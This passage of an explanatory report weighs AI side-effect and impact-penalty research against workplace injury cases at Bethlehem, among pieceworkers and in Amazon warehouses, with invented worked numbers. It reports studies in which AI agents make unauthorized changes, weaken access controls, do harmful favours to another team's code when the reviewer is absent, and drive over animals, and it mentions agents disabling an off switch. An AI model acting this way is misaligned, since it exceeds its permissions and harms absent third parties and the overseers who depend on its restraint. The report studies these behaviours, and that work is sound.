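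They did better in a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Without a penalty, another Claude model had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and an average score of 54.0 points. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the average score rose to 55.5. But each overseer had instructions to look for a particular kind of wrong, such as harm or dishonesty, which is far from the original idea of a penalty that works without anyone naming the harm.

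The method also requires someone to find out whether each decision was harmful. Overman and Bayati showed that the method can tolerate some delay and error in this information, but acknowledged that the information may rarely be available in practice. They also considered the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate.

### Side effects of language-model agents

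Other recent research has mostly measured side effects in language-model agents instead of penalizing them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. Success was only a weak sign of safety, since 12.8 percent of successful runs also had such changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and studies it in coding agents, which may delete unrelated files or weaken access controls while finishing a job. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases in which merely reading information permanently prevents an agent from making a change it needs to make.

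Armstrong and Levinstein warned that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects only one agent's options, and calls for a theory of how people can keep control over many agents that depend on one another. Shutting everything down would satisfy any limit on risk but provide no service.

Some researchers now label the effects of particular actions in advance. Kovalenko and Redchych's *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026) labels every software tool by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. A checking program can then replay an agent's actions and find any irreversible step that the user didn't approve, without a baseline or a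 penalty weight. This works only where someone has labeled the tools correctly. The small models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained also only partly extended their caution to unfamiliar tools.

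## Would a general impact penalty have caught these harms?

A general penalty on a firm's overall impact would probably have missed most of these harms. Where an employer could easily replace an injured worker, the penalty would have counted her injury as a short gap in staffing. A penalty that counted injuries directly could have done much better, but only if it had a high enough weight.

A penalty *detects* a harm if it scores the harmful policy worse than a safer one. It *deters* the harm if this leads the agent to choose a safer policy that still gets the work done. A penalty so heavy that the warehouse closes detects injuries but does not deter them in this sense.

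The penalties' designers tested them mainly on simulated agents, not on employers. The application to workplaces is this report's own analysis. It uses invented numbers, so it can show how a penalty would behave but not how many injuries it would have prevented.

### The firm as the agent

The agent in each system is whoever is optimizing for the target. In a warehouse, that is the firm. Under a piece rate, it is largely the worker, so the agent's own body is at risk.

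The state is whatever the penalty's designer decides to record, such as the number of filled posts, the injury log, or the condition of each worker's back. An unrecorded harm can't affect the penalty unless it changes something that is recorded.

"Doing nothing" is harder to define for a firm than for a robot. A robot can stand still, but a firm that does nothing might close the warehouse or keep last year's rate. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a baseline in which the AI was never switched on. The equivalent for a firm is that it never opened, in which case its workers would have had other jobs and some injuries in those jobs.

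Lindner and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not always safe. If a manager takes over a warehouse running at 350 items an hour and changes nothing, people keep getting hurt. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effects researchers use the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. A firm can therefore match its baseline exactly and still run a dangerous warehouse.

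### Pricing each injury

The invented warehouse can run at 200, 250, 300 or 350 items an hour, with 3, 5, 9 or 16 injuries a year per 100 workers. The simplest penalty counts every injury and compares the total with an idle warehouse, which has none:

score = rate − λ × injuries per 100 workers

This formula ignores the output lost to empty posts, which is too small to matter here. When λ is 10, a rate of 350 scores 190, 300 scores 210, 250 scores 200 and 200 scores 170, so the firm chooses 300.

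The penalty counts the harm at any positive λ but deters it only if λ is large enough. Raising the rate from 300 to 350 adds 50 items and seven injuries, so the firm keeps the fastest rate until λ reaches 50 ÷ 7, or about 7.1. At that weight, the penalty for one injury equals two years of a picker's output. The table shows the weights at which the firm would choose each rate under this penalty and four others.

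| What the penalty counts | 350 | 300 | 250 | 200 | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every injury | Below 7.1 | 7.1–12.5 | 12.5–25 | 25–66.7 | Above 66.7 |
| Injuries beyond the 4 that workers would have had in other jobs | Below 7.1 | 7.1–12.5 | 12.5–50 | Above 50 | Never |
| Injuries beyond the 5 at an existing rate of 250 | Below 7.1 | 7.1–12.5 | Above 12.5 | Never | Never |
| Work the firm loses, in worker-years | Below 357 | 357–625 | 625–1,250 | 1,250–3,333 | Above 3,333 |
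| Empty posts, after replacements have started | Always | Never | Never | Never | Never |

When the penalty counts every injury, the useful weights run from 7.1 to 66.7. This range is much wider than Armstrong and Levinstein feared it would be, but it depends on an accurate count of the one harm that matters.

### Injuries that come free

If the baseline is the existing rate of 250, the five injuries at that rate carry no penalty. The penalty would then give the firm no reason to slow down to 200, however high its weight. An absolute-value measure is even worse, because it penalizes the safer rate for having two fewer injuries than the baseline. With λ at 20, the rate of 200 would score only 160. In a warehouse already running at 350, none of the 16 injuries would be penalized.

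Krakovna and colleagues defend this treatment of defaults in their paper on future tasks. They argue that if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it, so it isn't a side effect of the agent's actions. This is reasonable for a robot that has just arrived in a room, but much less reasonable for a firm whose own earlier decisions produced the default.

A warehouse's current rate mostly reflects what the firm wants, which also weakens the assumption that the existing state reflects what people want. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar limitation in AI training, where a penalty for departing from a reference policy limits how much a model changes but "not the direction of that change".

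Amazon's Project Soteria came close to using existing injuries as a baseline when it looked for the fastest picking rate that would keep injuries below a threshold. This was a limit rather than a penalty, but Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can choose λ so that a penalty leads to the same solution as a constraint. In the invented warehouse, a limit of nine injuries a year gives the same result as any λ between 7.1 and 12.5.

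Exempting some injuries from the penalty isn't always a mistake. Suppose the workers would otherwise have had jobs with four injuries a year per 100 people. If the penalty counts only injuries beyond those four, a high weight leads the firm to choose 200 and never to close. That seems right, since closing the warehouse would only move the workers to jobs slightly more dangerous than picking at 200.

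### What the firm can still do

Attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect only "the agent's own options", as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts it. For a warehouse firm, those options are the other work it could do with its staff.

If an injured picker's replacement starts a week later, the injury leaves one post empty for one week out of fifty. The penalty is therefore a fiftieth of what it would be if each injury counted as a full unit, and λ has to be fifty times larger to have the same effect. If a designer set λ at 10, expecting the firm to choose 300, the firm would still run at 350.

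Raising the weight would discourage safety training, because the measure treats all lost work alike. At a weight of 400, the firm would choose 300, but one day of training for each of 100 workers would use 0.4 worker-years and add 160 points to the penalty. If the training halved the nine injuries, that would remove only 36 points, so the firm would avoid the training.

A state that records only headcount is even worse. Once the replacement starts, all 100 posts are full and the firm can reach every state it could reach before. Relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, although its discounted version would give a small penalty for the delay while the post was empty.

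Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar gap in penalties based on *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its control could stay the same, and the penalty would miss the loss. Relative reachability avoids this by counting each lost state separately. But that works only if sushi and vases are represented as different states, and a headcount is the same whether it includes an injured picker or the person who took her job.

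### Strain that builds up slowly

To catch delayed harm, Turner and colleagues simulate the agent taking an action and then doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent could consider jumping but couldn't plan its landing. Slow strain poses nearly the opposite problem, because the harm comes from repeating the action and the simulated agent stops after doing it once.

Suppose every shift at 350 items an hour adds one unit of strain to a picker's back, which fails at 200 units. On her fiftieth shift, the simulation compares 50 units of strain with 49. Her back holds in both cases, so a penalty that counts only failures is zero, and it stays at zero until the two-hundredth shift. If she leaves after 150 shifts and her back fails in her next job, the first firm incurs no penalty.

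Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would go on to do. This would compare 200 shifts of fast picking with none, and the injury would show up from the beginning. But the forecast would have to be long enough. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead, which is less than two weeks if each step is a shift.

A long forecast also requires knowing how the pace of work affects workers' backs months later. Taylor had no such evidence for his tasks, and Amazon's teams disagreed about the effect of speed. If the forecasting model contains no link between pace and injury, a longer forecast won't predict injuries caused by pace.

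### Bringing the worker back too soon

If the baseline is a world in which the firm never acted, an injured picker would still be healthy and available to work, so the firm is penalized for every day she is away. Suppose the penalty is one point a day and she needs 30 days to recover. Calling her back after five days avoids 25 points. If the early return carries a 20 percent chance of another 30-day absence, it adds only six points to the expected penalty, so the firm calls her back.

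This is a form of offsetting, but the firm restores only what the state records, which is her presence at work and not her health. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee staff that Amazon had pressured people to return too soon. Their accounts don't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the problem is realistic.

Good medical care is also a kind of offsetting, and a penalty ought to encourage it, but one with a stepwise baseline doesn't. Once the picker is hurt, the baseline for the firm's next action includes her injury, so treating her doesn't reduce the firm's penalty. Under an absolute-value measure, the firm may even be penalized for treating her, because her recovery increases what it can do.

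Lindner and colleagues suggested mapping the causes and effects in a task. The agent could then undo other changes, but not the consequences of reaching its goal. This might work for rescuing a vase, which has a clear end. They had no solution for tasks that earn reward continuously, and warehouse work is such a task because each item adds reward.

### Fewer injuries or milder ones

A penalty on the number of injuries would count a sprained wrist and a broken hip equally, so it could lead to the same mistake the AI made in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, where it chose poison over oxygen.

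*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with fewer severe injuries but more non-severe ones. If a traditional warehouse had equal numbers of each, the total would be higher with robots, so a penalty that counted all injuries equally would favor the traditional warehouse.

A penalty on lost workdays would favor warehouse robots. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that make people miss work, and explains that other injuries often lead to lighter duties. It warns that measures based on lost days may overlook chronic, repetitive injuries.

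The better choice depends on how bad a severe injury is compared with a minor one. In this example, robots add nearly two minor injuries for every severe one they prevent, so they reduce total harm if a severe injury is at least about twice as bad. Changing λ can't set this ratio, because λ multiplies the whole penalty and leaves the relative weights of the injuries the same.

### When the worker is part of the task

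Turner and colleagues illustrate one of their tests with a robotic factory assistant that should not injure workers. In the test, the agent can reach its goal by going around a person who paces back and forth. A warehouse firm can't avoid its pickers in this way, because they do the work. Even at the slowest work rate, three in every 100 are hurt each year, and only closing the warehouse would prevent all of those injuries.

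This makes a picker's injury more like breaking eggs for an omelette than like a robot breaking a vase in its path. But unlike the number of eggs an omelette needs, the number of injuries depends on how hard the firm chooses to work people. The penalty has to allow the injuries that come with a reasonable pace while discouraging the rest.

A general penalty would also count the work, since moving thousands of items changes the world far more visibly than straining a shoulder does. Suppose the measure adds one unit for each injury and one for every ten items picked per hour. The penalty weights that slow the firm without closing it then range from about 4.2 to 8.7, instead of 7.1 to 66.7 when only injuries count. If every item counts as a unit, the range shrinks to between 0.88 and 0.99, which a designer could easily miss.

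Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Penalizing atypical actions rarely interferes with ordinary work. Picking an item is among the most typical actions in a warehouse, and the injuries come from doing it too fast and too often.

### The best case for a general penalty

A defender of impact penalties could reply that most of these failures come from a poor choice of state representation, forecast or measure. The representation could include each worker individually, even after she leaves. Hiring a replacement would then no longer hide an injury, and a long enough forecast could include a back injury that appears in her next job.

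More detail can create new problems, though. Suppose the state records whether each of 100 workers is healthy or permanently injured, and relative reachability gives every combination equal weight. Each injury then puts half of the remaining combinations out of reach. The penalty before weighting is almost the same for nine injuries (0.998) as for 16 (0.99998). The firm would run at 350 for any λ below about 350 and close for any λ above that, without ever choosing a slower rate. This is the sudden jump from harm to idleness that Armstrong and Levinstein warned about.

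Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That could correct the calculation, but somebody would have to say how much workers' health matters, and a general penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal, to describe the world with millions or billions of coarse variables, would probably do little to protect pickers. They wanted to exclude the AI's own electricity use from these variables but allowed a county's total, in which the AI's use might be too small to notice. Seven extra injuries could likewise go unnoticed in a county's health statistics.

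A less prominent proposal in their paper looks more promising. It uses a large set of utility functions (numerical descriptions of what someone might value) and bases the penalty on the largest expected difference the AI makes to any of them. Its success would depend on the set including each worker's own interests. If it did, a 16 percent yearly risk of injury would bring a larger penalty than a 9 percent risk.

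The penalty should also depend on the risk of injury rather than on the number of injuries in a particular year. If injuries occur independently, then in roughly one year in ten a warehouse running at 350 would, by luck, have no more injuries than one running at 300. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities for a related reason, to separate an agent's effects from random disturbances. As of 2021, they knew of no penalty that did so.

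A one-sided measure, which penalizes only losses, would not penalize the firm for reducing injuries. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that penalizing both gains and losses can hinder desirable changes. But penalizing gains also discourages an agent from disabling its off switch, so a designer could penalize only losses in workers' health and both gains and losses in the firm's own power.

Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted to cap the reward for the task, so that a large enough gain could never outweigh the penalty. A cap would help a great deal in the warehouse. Suppose 250 items an hour are enough to fill every order and the firm earns nothing for more. A rate of 350 then scores 250 − 16λ, while a rate of 250 scores 250 − 5λ. The firm would choose 250 at any positive weight up to 25, whereas without the cap the weight had to be at least 12.5. However, much of the protection would come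 from changing the target, and only a little from the penalty.

### Verdicts on the three systems

A general impact penalty would probably not have detected fatigue or injury under scientific management, because nobody recorded them in a way that distinguished timed workers from others. It might have detected workers' loss of control over their jobs, for which there is better evidence. As managers took over craftsmen's knowledge and workers became easier to replace, the firm could do more, and a two-sided measure counts gains in ability as well as losses.

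The same measure would have penalized a harmless improvement, such as a crane that lifted the pig iron, just as heavily. At a high enough weight, it might have kept Bethlehem loading 12½ tons per man, but it would not have shown what was wrong with 47½. Taylor's rule for rest would have protected the men more directly if anyone had properly tested it.

**Piece rates.** A penalty looks most likely to detect the harm here if the worker is treated as the agent. An injured shoulder limits what she can do in almost any job, and she can't replace it the way a firm can replace an injured worker. A penalty for losing future options would therefore detect the injury and, with a long enough forecast, the strain leading up to it.

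It is much more doubtful that the penalty would deter the worker, since she already has a strong reason to protect her body and may still hurry because she needs the money. Resting isn't a safe baseline for someone who can't afford to lose a day's pay. If the employer is the agent instead, hiring replacements for injured workers can hide the harm. When many small growers each injure only a few people, each grower might also look like a low-impact agent.

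A penalty on the firm's lost options would barely have detected the harm at Amazon's warehouses, because injured workers were only a small share of the people who left. A penalty on recorded injuries could have detected more of the harm, but not the injuries missing from the logs. It might also have deterred some injuries, because a firm can lower its required work rate and still ship orders. The weight needed to do so is unknown, because the effect of the work rate on injuries is poorly measured.

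### Who would have set the weight?

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ roughly expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be. In a workplace, this would protect workers least where managers were most confident in their targets. Taylor was sure that his tasks harmed nobody well suited to them, and Amazon denies that speed causes injuries, so both would have had grounds for setting λ close to zero.

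In their later work, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. For agents that only estimated the bonus for future tasks, they counted 90 percent of the full reward as completing it. In the invented warehouse, 90 percent of 350 is 315, so only the fastest rate qualifies and the rule prevents no injuries. If the task is to ship at least 200 items an hour, the same rule allows a weight of up to 66.7. Whoever defines the task therefore largely decides how much the penalty protects workers.

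Other methods also require someone to make a similar choice. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that gives priority to the assigned task and reduces side effects only within a *slack*, an allowed loss of performance. Amazon's leaders allowed almost no slack when they asked Project Soteria for fewer injuries without lower productivity. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ automatically, but someone still has to choose the target rate of harm.

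Amazon could have set its own limit when Project Elderwand proposed a maximum of 1,940 picks per shift. It didn't enforce the proposed maximum, and internal documents gave the potential effect on "customer experience" as the reason, according to the news report *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office republished. This shows that a firm can have an estimate of a safer pace and choose not to use it. It doesn't prove that Amazon knowingly accepted the injuries, because Amazon disputes that the proposal would have worked.

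In the invented warehouse, a manager who counted an injury as one lost week of work would have set the penalty weight λ at about 0.07. Lowering the rate from 350 to 300 would have required a weight roughly 100 times as large.

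## Would counting workers' own welfare have done better?

An objective that included workers' own welfare would probably have detected these harms much better than a general impact penalty. Replacing an injured picker restores the firm's options but not hers, so a measure of her future would still show the loss. But someone would have to find out how much the injury harms her and decide how heavily to count it, and the firm would have to agree to count it. Researchers have tried such objectives only on simulated agents and language models.

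### Adding other people's futures to the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from a remark in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They reward an agent for leaving other people well off, not for changing little. On most steps the agent gets only its ordinary reward, multiplied by α₁. On its last step it also gets a share of what others can expect afterward:

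last reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

V is a *value function*, which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onward. The designer may not know what other people want, so P(V) is the probability of each possible value function. γ discounts future reward. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", and if α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

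This version assumes that other people act only after the agent has finished, so an agent that would leave them badly off can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if the agent's reward is negative on every step, rewards aren't discounted, and finishing is always possible. A warehouse that earns money from every item doesn't meet the first condition. It is better suited to a second version, in which everyone acts at the same time and the agent gets a share of the others' rewards on every step.

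They tested the second version in a simulated workshop with one key, which each of two agents needs to make a box. Each step deducts a point, and the second agent loses 100 points if it never gets the key.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
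| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent from losing 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. A very high coefficient can be wasteful. In another example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a garden's owner gave up 50 points for a fence to prevent a trespass that would have lost the owner 20.

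The published version of the paper (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with one based on Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks, which considers only what the agent could do next. In a simulated kitchen, both approaches led the agent to close the fridge so that the next cook's ingredients wouldn't spoil. When the next cook's abilities differed from the agent's, counting the cook's own future sometimes prevented more harm. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines side effects by what other agents can still do.

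### The picker and her replacement

A picker's value function can reflect slow strain before anything fails. If her back has used up 150 of its 200 units of strain, her prospects are worse than if it were fresh, even if it holds until her next job. The function also reflects how severe an injury is, since a broken hip lowers its value more than a sprained wrist does.

The result still depends on how the designer combines different people's values. Suppose a picker's future is worth 100 points to her while she is healthy and 60 after a permanent injury. Her replacement was unemployed, and the job raises the value of his future from 70 to 100. A third person looks for work, finds none, and stays at 50.

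| How the designer combines the three values | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 220 | 210 | −10 |
| Add them up, but ignore gains | 220 | 180 | −40 |
| Count only the worst-off person | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Simple addition lets the replacement's gain cancel most of the picker's loss from the injury. Alamdari and colleagues offer all three methods, and the one that ignores gains seems best here because it doesn't give the firm credit for hiring someone to replace a person it hurt. Looking only at the worst-off person misses the injury completely. In a later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), they also suggest giving more weight to people with poorer prospects, or letting the members of a group vote on a shared value function. Weighting by prospects would count the injured picker more heavily without ignoring everyone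 except the worst-off person.

The coefficient α₂ also has to be large enough. In the invented warehouse, raising the rate from 300 items an hour to 350 adds 50 items and seven injuries. If each injury costs a worker 40 points, the firm slows down once α₂ exceeds 50 ÷ 280, or about 0.18. If the replacements' gains count too, α₂ has to exceed 0.71.

These thresholds depend on an arbitrary scale. If the designer measured workers' futures from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, both coefficients would have to be a hundred times larger. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this. They also leave open how to obtain realistic value functions.

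A worker's welfare includes her pay as well as her health. A grower who counted pieceworkers' welfare might keep a piece rate that hurt some of them, if the higher earnings were worth more to them than the added risk. That reasoning is less convincing when a worker accepts the risk only because she needs to pay the rent. Warehouse workers on hourly pay gain nothing from working faster, so counting their welfare would more clearly favor slowing down.

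### Trading places

An agent can avoid guessing at other people's values by using its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that imagines swapping positions with someone else and asks how much reward it would then expect:

combined value = β × value in its own place + (1 − β) × value in the other's place

The *selfishness* weight, β, runs from 0 to 1. An agent with β at 1 considers only itself.

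In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. Either could hurt the other in a collision, depending on the direction of the collision. The robot earned a point for each step it survived, and harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Selfish robots therefore harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming it. A robot with a fixed 100-point penalty for harming the cat also did less harm, but its designer had to specify that harm in advance.

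In a second test, a robot and a simulated human collected batteries, each worth less than the one before. They shared the rewards most equally when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

Managers can do something similar. Taylor could imagine himself in the machinists' place, and he put pressure on them anyway. Imagining oneself in another's place also works only when the two have similar needs. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. A fit manager who tries picking for an hour may find it easy, and he imagines doing the job with his own health and savings rather than the worker's. A firm cannot be physically injured, so software that judged injuries by the firm's rewards would again count only the posts left empty.

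### Asking before changing anything

Another approach is to have the agent ask its user what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. It leaves the unknown ones alone until its user gives permission. To limit the number of questions, the agent first rules out asking about any feature that its best plans would never affect. It then picks the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a different question.

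Suppose a warehouse firm may ask about only one change. Dropping the pauses between shelves would add 40 items an hour, ending two-person lifts would add 25, and shrinking the break room would add 5. To limit what it could miss, the firm asks about the pauses. If the answer is no, it could have missed at most the 25 items from ending two-person lifts, whereas asking about either of the other changes could make it miss 40.

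This method matched an exhaustive search for the best question wherever the researchers compared them, and took less computing time, in 1,500 simulated trials with a robot that might dirty carpets. It chooses questions by how much the answer would help the task rather than by how much harm a change might do. Anything the agent hasn't asked about stays forbidden, which makes this less worrying.

A strict rule against any change would stop a warehouse from operating, since every shift tires someone. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang and colleagues look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Their earlier paper has a more useful idea for workers, which is to let some features change as long as they return to normal by the end. For example, a picker could tire during a shift if she recovered by the next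 morning. Taylor promised something close to this, but here the firm would have to check that she had recovered.

The agent asks the user who gave it the task. In a warehouse, that would be the firm, which can't sensibly give permission to strain a picker's shoulder. The designer could have the agent ask the pickers instead, but without a legal right to be consulted, they would depend on the firm to include them.

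### Learning the penalty from complaints

People can also report harm after it happens. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had agents learn a penalty from human feedback or their own exploration. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey of such methods, the agent may be able to observe a side effect only through the penalty it receives. The survey recommends added penalties for effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety, which might include a sore wrist but surely not a permanent back injury.

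An agent that can observe only the penalty learns nothing from a worker who keeps quiet. Zhang and colleagues' agent has a similar weakness because it takes each answer as true. A picker who fears dismissal may say she can manage without the pauses, or say nothing about her shoulder. Many workers in the poultry plants and at Amazon had not reported their pain or injuries, and some at Amazon said they feared the consequences.

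If workers hid the same share of injuries at every pace, a larger penalty weight could make up for the missing reports. But a faster pace may make workers more afraid to report injuries. Suppose workers in the invented warehouse report 80 percent of the nine injuries at 300 items an hour but only 45 percent of the 16 injuries at 350. Both paces then produce 7.2 reports per 100 workers, so no penalty based on reports would make the firm slow from 350 to 300.

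Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback biased what their agents recognized as side effects in different ways. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combines explicit and implicit feedback, and reports good results in four simulated settings. For workers, unpaid days off could serve as implicit feedback, since workers can take them without complaining to a manager. A firm could suppress that signal too, by offering fewer days off. Anonymous surveys run by someone outside the firm would probably be more reliable.

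Even honest answers don't give the owner a reason to act on them. A firm can restore the original objective by setting α₂ to zero, and nothing in the method prevents this. In the simulated workshop, a tiny coefficient was enough because returning the key meant losing only one point, whereas the invented firm would have to give up 50 items an hour at every post. These methods would be useful only to an owner who already cared about workers, who could use them to act on that concern more consistently.

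### Will a language model pay to spare an animal?

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents treat living things that their objective leaves out. Nine language models each directed two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could drive over the animal with no fuel penalty or go around it, usually using 2 units of fuel. Hitting a rock carried a penalty of 10 units. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the penalties.

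One briefing scored the crew on deliveries, teamwork and "morality", which it didn't define. The other left out morality, and neither mentioned animals. Each model played 30 shifts under each briefing. The table shows how often four of the models drove over an animal in their way.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
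| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Naming the omitted quantity worked even better. Telling the models in the briefing that the treatment of animals counted toward the score reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 19.0 to 0.6 percent and Haiku's from 7.5 to 0.4 percent. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had a much smaller effect.

The vaguer instruction was easily weakened. Sonnet 5 drove over about 3 percent of animals when the briefing had no section on the tractor's controls, and 18 percent when it included four points about them. A firm that added a line about workers' health to an agent's long operating instructions might get a similarly weak result. Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals as the fuel needed to go around one rose from 1 unit to 8, with the rate increasing from 17 to 39 percent.

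All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farm's property, though some of the wild species may also count as pests. If that suspicion is right, the models behaved somewhat like a firm that protects workers only to the extent that replacing them is expensive.

The game is still very different from a warehouse. Each animal death was certain and immediate, and the model was shown what preventing it would require. In a warehouse, a higher work rate only makes injuries more likely, often months later, and the software that sets the rate may have no record of them. Sparing animals also required little sacrifice from the crews. They never ran out of fuel, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which killed the smallest share of animals, was also the best harvester.

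### A penalty for harmful favors

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a harm penalty. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase. One needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the reviewer who had to approve such changes had stopped responding. The owner could make the change anyway, which the researchers call a favor. The obvious change would break software belonging to a third team that wasn't there to object, but a harmless alternative always existed. For example, instead of raising a size limit for every service, the owner could add a separate limit for the one that needed it.

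Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, the same amount they earned for passing one of their own. The researchers ran 20 sequences of ten tasks with one model, GPT-6 Luna. The share of favors that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, and the share of tasks with a favor fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. They also tried automatic reports of the damage without a point penalty. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

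| Condition | Favors in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report naming the failed tests and the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report identifying the exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, while harmless ones became more common, so the agents weren't just helping less. The small drop in total favors could be chance. But the reports worked nearly as well as the penalty without reducing help, which suggests that agents did many of the harmful favors because they didn't know about the damage. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of information, because agents under the penalty also learned how many tests had failed, and the reports came with an instruction to take the damage into account.

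These agents are more like a manager who doesn't know about the injuries than one who knows and prefers the output. The absent team's tests also detected the damage after every task, whereas an injured worker may stay silent or leave before her back fails. The agents gave up little by choosing the harmless alternative, while a warehouse that slows its work rate loses output every hour. The effect may vary between models. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, at most 1.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favors did harm on such tasks, so a penalty would have had almost nothing to correct.

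## Have penalties on harm worked in the workplace?

Governments have been trying for more than a century to make employers take injuries into account, with mixed results. Charging employers for injuries usually lowers the number of insurance claims and probably prevents some injuries. But a firm can also lower its claims by giving injured workers light work or discouraging them from reporting, and most studies can't distinguish between these responses.

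The main instruments resemble parts of an impact penalty.

| Instrument | Example | Counterpart in an impact penalty | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on harm | Insurance premiums that rise with a firm's claims | The penalty weight, λ | Fewer claims, and probably somewhat fewer injuries |
| Cap | A maximum working day | A constraint | Some good evidence for shorter hours, little for limits on pace |
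| Disclosure | Written notice of quotas | Better measurement | Unclear |
| Change of objective | Hourly pay instead of piece rates | A new reward | Fewer accidents among Swedish loggers; doubtful for injury-free bonuses |

### Coal deaths after employers became liable

In the early twentieth century, an injured American worker usually had to show that the employer had been negligent, and could lose if their own carelessness had contributed. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work regardless of fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that under the old system, the families of workers killed on the job received only about half a year's earnings on average, because many got nothing. In most states, the new laws gave families the equivalent of roughly two to eight years' earnings.

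Coal mining deaths rose under laws that made accidents more expensive for employers, although reformers had expected employers to respond by preventing accidents. Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for differences in mining regulations, machinery, coal prices and strikes. Death rates were 28 percent higher under workers' compensation laws and 20 percent higher under employers' liability laws, which made it easier for workers to sue. A 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners.

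Fishback and Kantor blame the way miners were paid. Employers paid coal loaders by the ton, and the loaders worked in remote parts of the mine where supervisors seldom saw them. A miner who stopped to set props under the roof lost loading time. Under the old law, a miner who hurried and got hurt might receive nothing, but compensation reduced the financial risk of hurrying. Employers could have prevented more roof falls only by hiring many more supervisors, so they paid the claims.

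An invented example shows how both sides could reason this way. Suppose a miner can earn an extra $8 a year by setting fewer roof props, which raises his yearly risk of a disabling accident by two percentage points. If the accident would cost him $500, the added risk costs him $10 a year on average, so he sets all the props. If compensation covers $300 of that, the added risk costs him only $4, so he skips some. His employer now pays an extra $6 a year on average, but if closer supervision would cost $20 per miner, the employer has no financial reason to provide it.

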